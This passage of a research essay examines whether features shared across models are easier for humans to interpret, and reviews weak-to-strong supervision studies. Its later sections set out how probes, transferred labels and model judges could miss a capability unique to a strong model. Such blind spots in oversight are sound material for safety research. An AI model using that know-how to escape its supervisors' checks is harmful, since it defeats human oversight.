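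Language models have many candidates for the bottom right cell, because many poorly matched latents have no clear meaning. But unstable SAE training also produces such latents. A plausible label isn't decisive either, since researchers can find plausible labels for latents from models with random weights.

Supervisors would worry most about a feature that only the strongest model has, that nobody can name and that supports an important ability. There seems to be no demonstrated example in a language model. The nearest case comes from AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from it that appeared to go beyond what human players knew. Four top grandmasters got better at solving positions that illustrated these concepts after studying examples. People can therefore learn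 some unfamiliar concepts from examples, even if they have no name for them at first. The study compared AlphaZero only with people, so it doesn't show whether other chess programs have the same concepts.

### Are shared features easier to name?

The most direct evidence comes from vision models. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 of them on 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they made a table $S$ of how similar its activations were for every pair of images. They then approximated the table with 50 dimensions:

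$$S \approx W W^\top, \qquad W \ge 0.$$

Each column of $W$ is one dimension and gives every image a weight. One column might give high weights to animals and another to red things. All the models saw the same images, so these columns can be compared directly, without a stitch. Mahner and colleagues matched them one to one between models and scored each dimension by its average squared cosine with its partners, corrected for chance. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Even the most widely shared dimensions fell well short of the 0.84 that repeated runs on a single model typically reached.

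They then showed people the 64 highest-weighted images for each of 1,059 dimensions and asked what the images had in common. For 78% of the least shared dimensions, the majority answer was "nothing". The same was true of 4% of the most shared dimensions, while for 80% of them people saw a common meaning, with or without a common appearance. The least shared dimensions that people could interpret mostly reflected visual properties such as colour or texture.

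The less shared dimensions also contributed to how models arrange images by similarity. When Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time, the damage to the reconstructed similarities had almost no correlation with how widely the dimension was shared (0.01). This test doesn't measure how much a dimension contributes to what a model can do. Across models, how widely the dimensions were shared had almost no correlation with how well the model classified images (−0.04).

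Some of the 78% may be artefacts of the method. A dimension that changes whenever the factorisation is rerun would match poorly across models and probably look meaningless. Repeating the analysis with only the dimensions that recur across reruns on the same model would show how much this affects the result. Mahner and colleagues also note that their method can't recover features in superposition, and language models probably store most of their features this way.

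Mahner and colleagues examined nine vision models that had received further training to match human judgements of similarity. In eight of them, this training made the dimensions more widely shared. Human judgements may therefore favour the same properties that models tend to converge on without such training, which could explain why shared dimensions tend to be easier for humans to understand.

### Brains and word ratings

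Brain recordings point the same way, also in vision models. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, studied more than 200,000 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They used linear regression to predict each component from another network's activations, and then from fMRI scans of people looking at the same images. Most components were idiosyncratic, even among networks that differed only in seed. The ones that other networks predicted well were also the ones that brain activity predicted well:

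| Networks differ in | Correlation | After controlling for the component's variance rank |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Much of the relationship thus arises because components with high variance are easier to predict from anything. Each regression also had only about 700 images to learn from, so a low-variance component could score near zero even if the other network contained the same information. Components labelled idiosyncratic may often just have too little variance for the regression to detect them in the other network.

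In the preprint of the same study, Chen and Bonner (2024) compared how networks arranged images with how similar the images' captions were in meaning. For the 100 most shared components of a late layer, the correlation was 0.35, and for the 100 least shared it was 0.00. Networks with random weights also had shared components, but the most shared of these had a correlation of only 0.03 and mostly reflected simple patterns of light and dark. A feature can therefore be shared because of the input alone, without capturing any of the meaning people see in it.

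Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, selected some sentences that language models represented similarly and others that they represented differently. The models predicted human brain responses better for the sentences they represented similarly. This suggests that models and brains share something, but the study selected sentences rather than features. Even if a feature helps predict brain responses, people may not be able to name it, because they can't describe everything their brains respond to.

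Models can also differ consistently on properties that people name all the time. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten language models rate over 100,000 words on scales such as concreteness, morality and association with a gender. Each model rated each word five times. They split the rating of word $i$ by model $j$ on attempt $k$ into parts:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}.$$

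Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\tau_i$ is the effect of word $i$ that the models share, $\beta_j$ is model $j$'s tendency to rate everything high or low, $\iota_{ij}$ is the effect specific to model $j$'s ratings of word $i$, and $\epsilon_{ijk}$ is noise. If one model rates every word a point higher than the others do, the difference goes into $\beta_j$, but if it does so only for "nurse", the difference goes into $\iota_{ij}$.

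Consensus about words accounted for 32.1% of the variance on average, and the idiosyncratic part for 16.9%. The idiosyncratic share was 4.8% for how pleasant a word is and 34.0% for gender association. A model's deviations on one scale were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other scales than from other models' deviations, so the deviations are related across scales. However, each model always received the same prompt for a given scale, and other wordings might produce different deviations.

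This is evidence of unshared but nameable behaviour, since every scale has a human name. It doesn't show whether the models have different features or use the same features differently. The models' ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings, between 0.48 and 0.67 on average. Correlating the consensus and idiosyncratic parts of the models' ratings with human ratings separately would test whether the shared part is closer to human judgement.

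### Weak-to-strong supervision

Researchers study how people might supervise a more capable model by replacing the people with a weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, let it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They compared the result with the same strong model fine-tuned on correct answers:

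$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}.$$

For example, if the three accuracies are 70%, 60% and 80%, the strong model has recovered half of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% when an extra loss term encouraged it to be confident even where it disagreed with the labels. It recovered much less when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

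Burns and colleagues explain the success by supposing that the strong model already represents the task well, so the supervisor only has to draw this knowledge out. The supervisor doesn't need the relevant feature itself. Suppose its labels are right 84% of the time and the strong model has a feature that is always right. Training will tend to select that feature if nothing else in the strong model fits the labels better. But if the strong model also has a feature that predicts all the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, that feature fits perfectly and training may select it instead.

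Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have good representations of human behaviour, which would make this kind of imitation more likely. They add that the pretraining text already contains human-level answers to their tasks. Knowledge beyond that level might be harder to draw out. Theory doesn't remove this worry. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), for example, assumes that the strong model knows the subspaces relevant to each task.

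A supervisor can also contribute knowledge of its own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, and the students recovered 46% of the gap on average. The students trained on weak labels also correctly answered 42% of the test questions that the weak supervisor got right but the strong model got wrong even after training on correct answers. Goel and colleagues attribute this entirely to knowledge from the supervisor. That is too strong a claim, because another training run of the strong model would also get some of these questions right by luck. Training it on correct answers with a second seed would show how many.

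Students also gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, and −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. Differences between models can help supervision as well as hinder it.

More recent methods recover much more of the gap. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict from the weak model's activations whether each label is correct, and keeps only the labels that seem reliable. Strong models trained on those labels matched models trained on correct answers in several domains, including strategy games. But if the weak model has no feature for what makes a problem hard, its activations may not indicate that its label is wrong.

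Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had a team of Claude agents search for better methods. On chat preferences, the agents recovered 0.97 of the gap, compared with 0.23 for the best method that two of the researchers had tuned by hand. One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, looks for a direction in the strong model's activations that gives consistent verdicts when the order of two answers is swapped. It then uses the weak labels to decide which end of that direction means "better". This comes close to using a feature of the strong model that the supervisor may not have.

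Another method scored 0.75 by keeping the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted the strong model's own way of grouping them. This selection could discard the cases where only the strong model has the relevant feature. The agents could also get scores based on the correct answers as often as they liked, and supervisors of a model beyond human ability couldn't provide such scores. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, it gave no improvement beyond noise.

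### What a supervisor could miss

Suppose a strong model has a feature that no other model has, and uses it to recognise a kind of security flaw in code that weaker models and human reviewers overlook. Several convenient ways of supervising the strong model would then fail.

Labels carried over from other models wouldn't cover an unshared feature. In the shared dictionary of Ognev and colleagues, one description can serve every model, but only for features in the dictionary. The usual quality scores might not reveal the gap. Kim and colleagues, who built the universal adapters, trained one SAE in their common space on four models. It left 13–15% of the variance unexplained in those models and only 11% in OLMo, which it wasn't trained on. But these scores cover only what reaches the common space, and that space captured OLMo's activations less well than any other model's.

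A probe that detects flawed code could have the same blind spot if it is transferred from a weaker model. Like an SAE transferred by a stitch, it can't respond to a feature that lies in a direction the linear map ignores. It would still respond to familiar kinds of flaw, so it could seem to work well in tests.

Asking other models to check the strong model's work wouldn't help if they also lack the feature. Models are also biased judges. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade answers from 39 others and found that each judge favoured models whose answers resembled its own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51% against 41%).

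Shared features don't guarantee good supervision, because models can also share mistakes. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Goel and colleagues corrected for chance agreement and found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If every model overlooks the same flaw, a supervisor won't see any disagreement that would reveal it.

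However, if people can label examples of what an unshared feature detects, they can train a new probe directly on the strong model, without a map from another model. If the feature detects a flaw, they don't need to understand the flaw as long as they can check its consequences, for instance by running an attack to see whether it succeeds. Unshared features mainly prevent people from reusing tools built for other models. Detecting a feature remains hard when people can neither describe it nor check outcomes.

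### Pointing at what the panel lacks

One reply is that a feature is easier to locate if other models don't share it. Wu and Che's reference atlas subtracts whatever a panel of other models can predict, so the flaw detector should be in the remainder if the panel has nothing like it. A supervisor could search the remainder without knowing in advance what to look for.

But finding the feature doesn't explain it. Wu and Che note that the panel provides no descriptions for latents in the remainder, so each needs its own hypothesis and a check on new text. The objectives they planted were also easy to describe. A harder test would plant a behaviour with no simple description and give the auditor no prompts chosen to bring it out.

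For supervision, the panel should consist of models whose features people have already studied, even if stronger models would predict more of the new model's activations. Adding a second equally strong model to the panel could remove the flaw detector from the remainder without helping people understand the detector.

When no description works for a latent from the remainder, the chess study suggests that researchers could show people examples that strongly activate it and test whether they learn to recognise new ones. Those who do could label data for a probe before anyone has named the feature.
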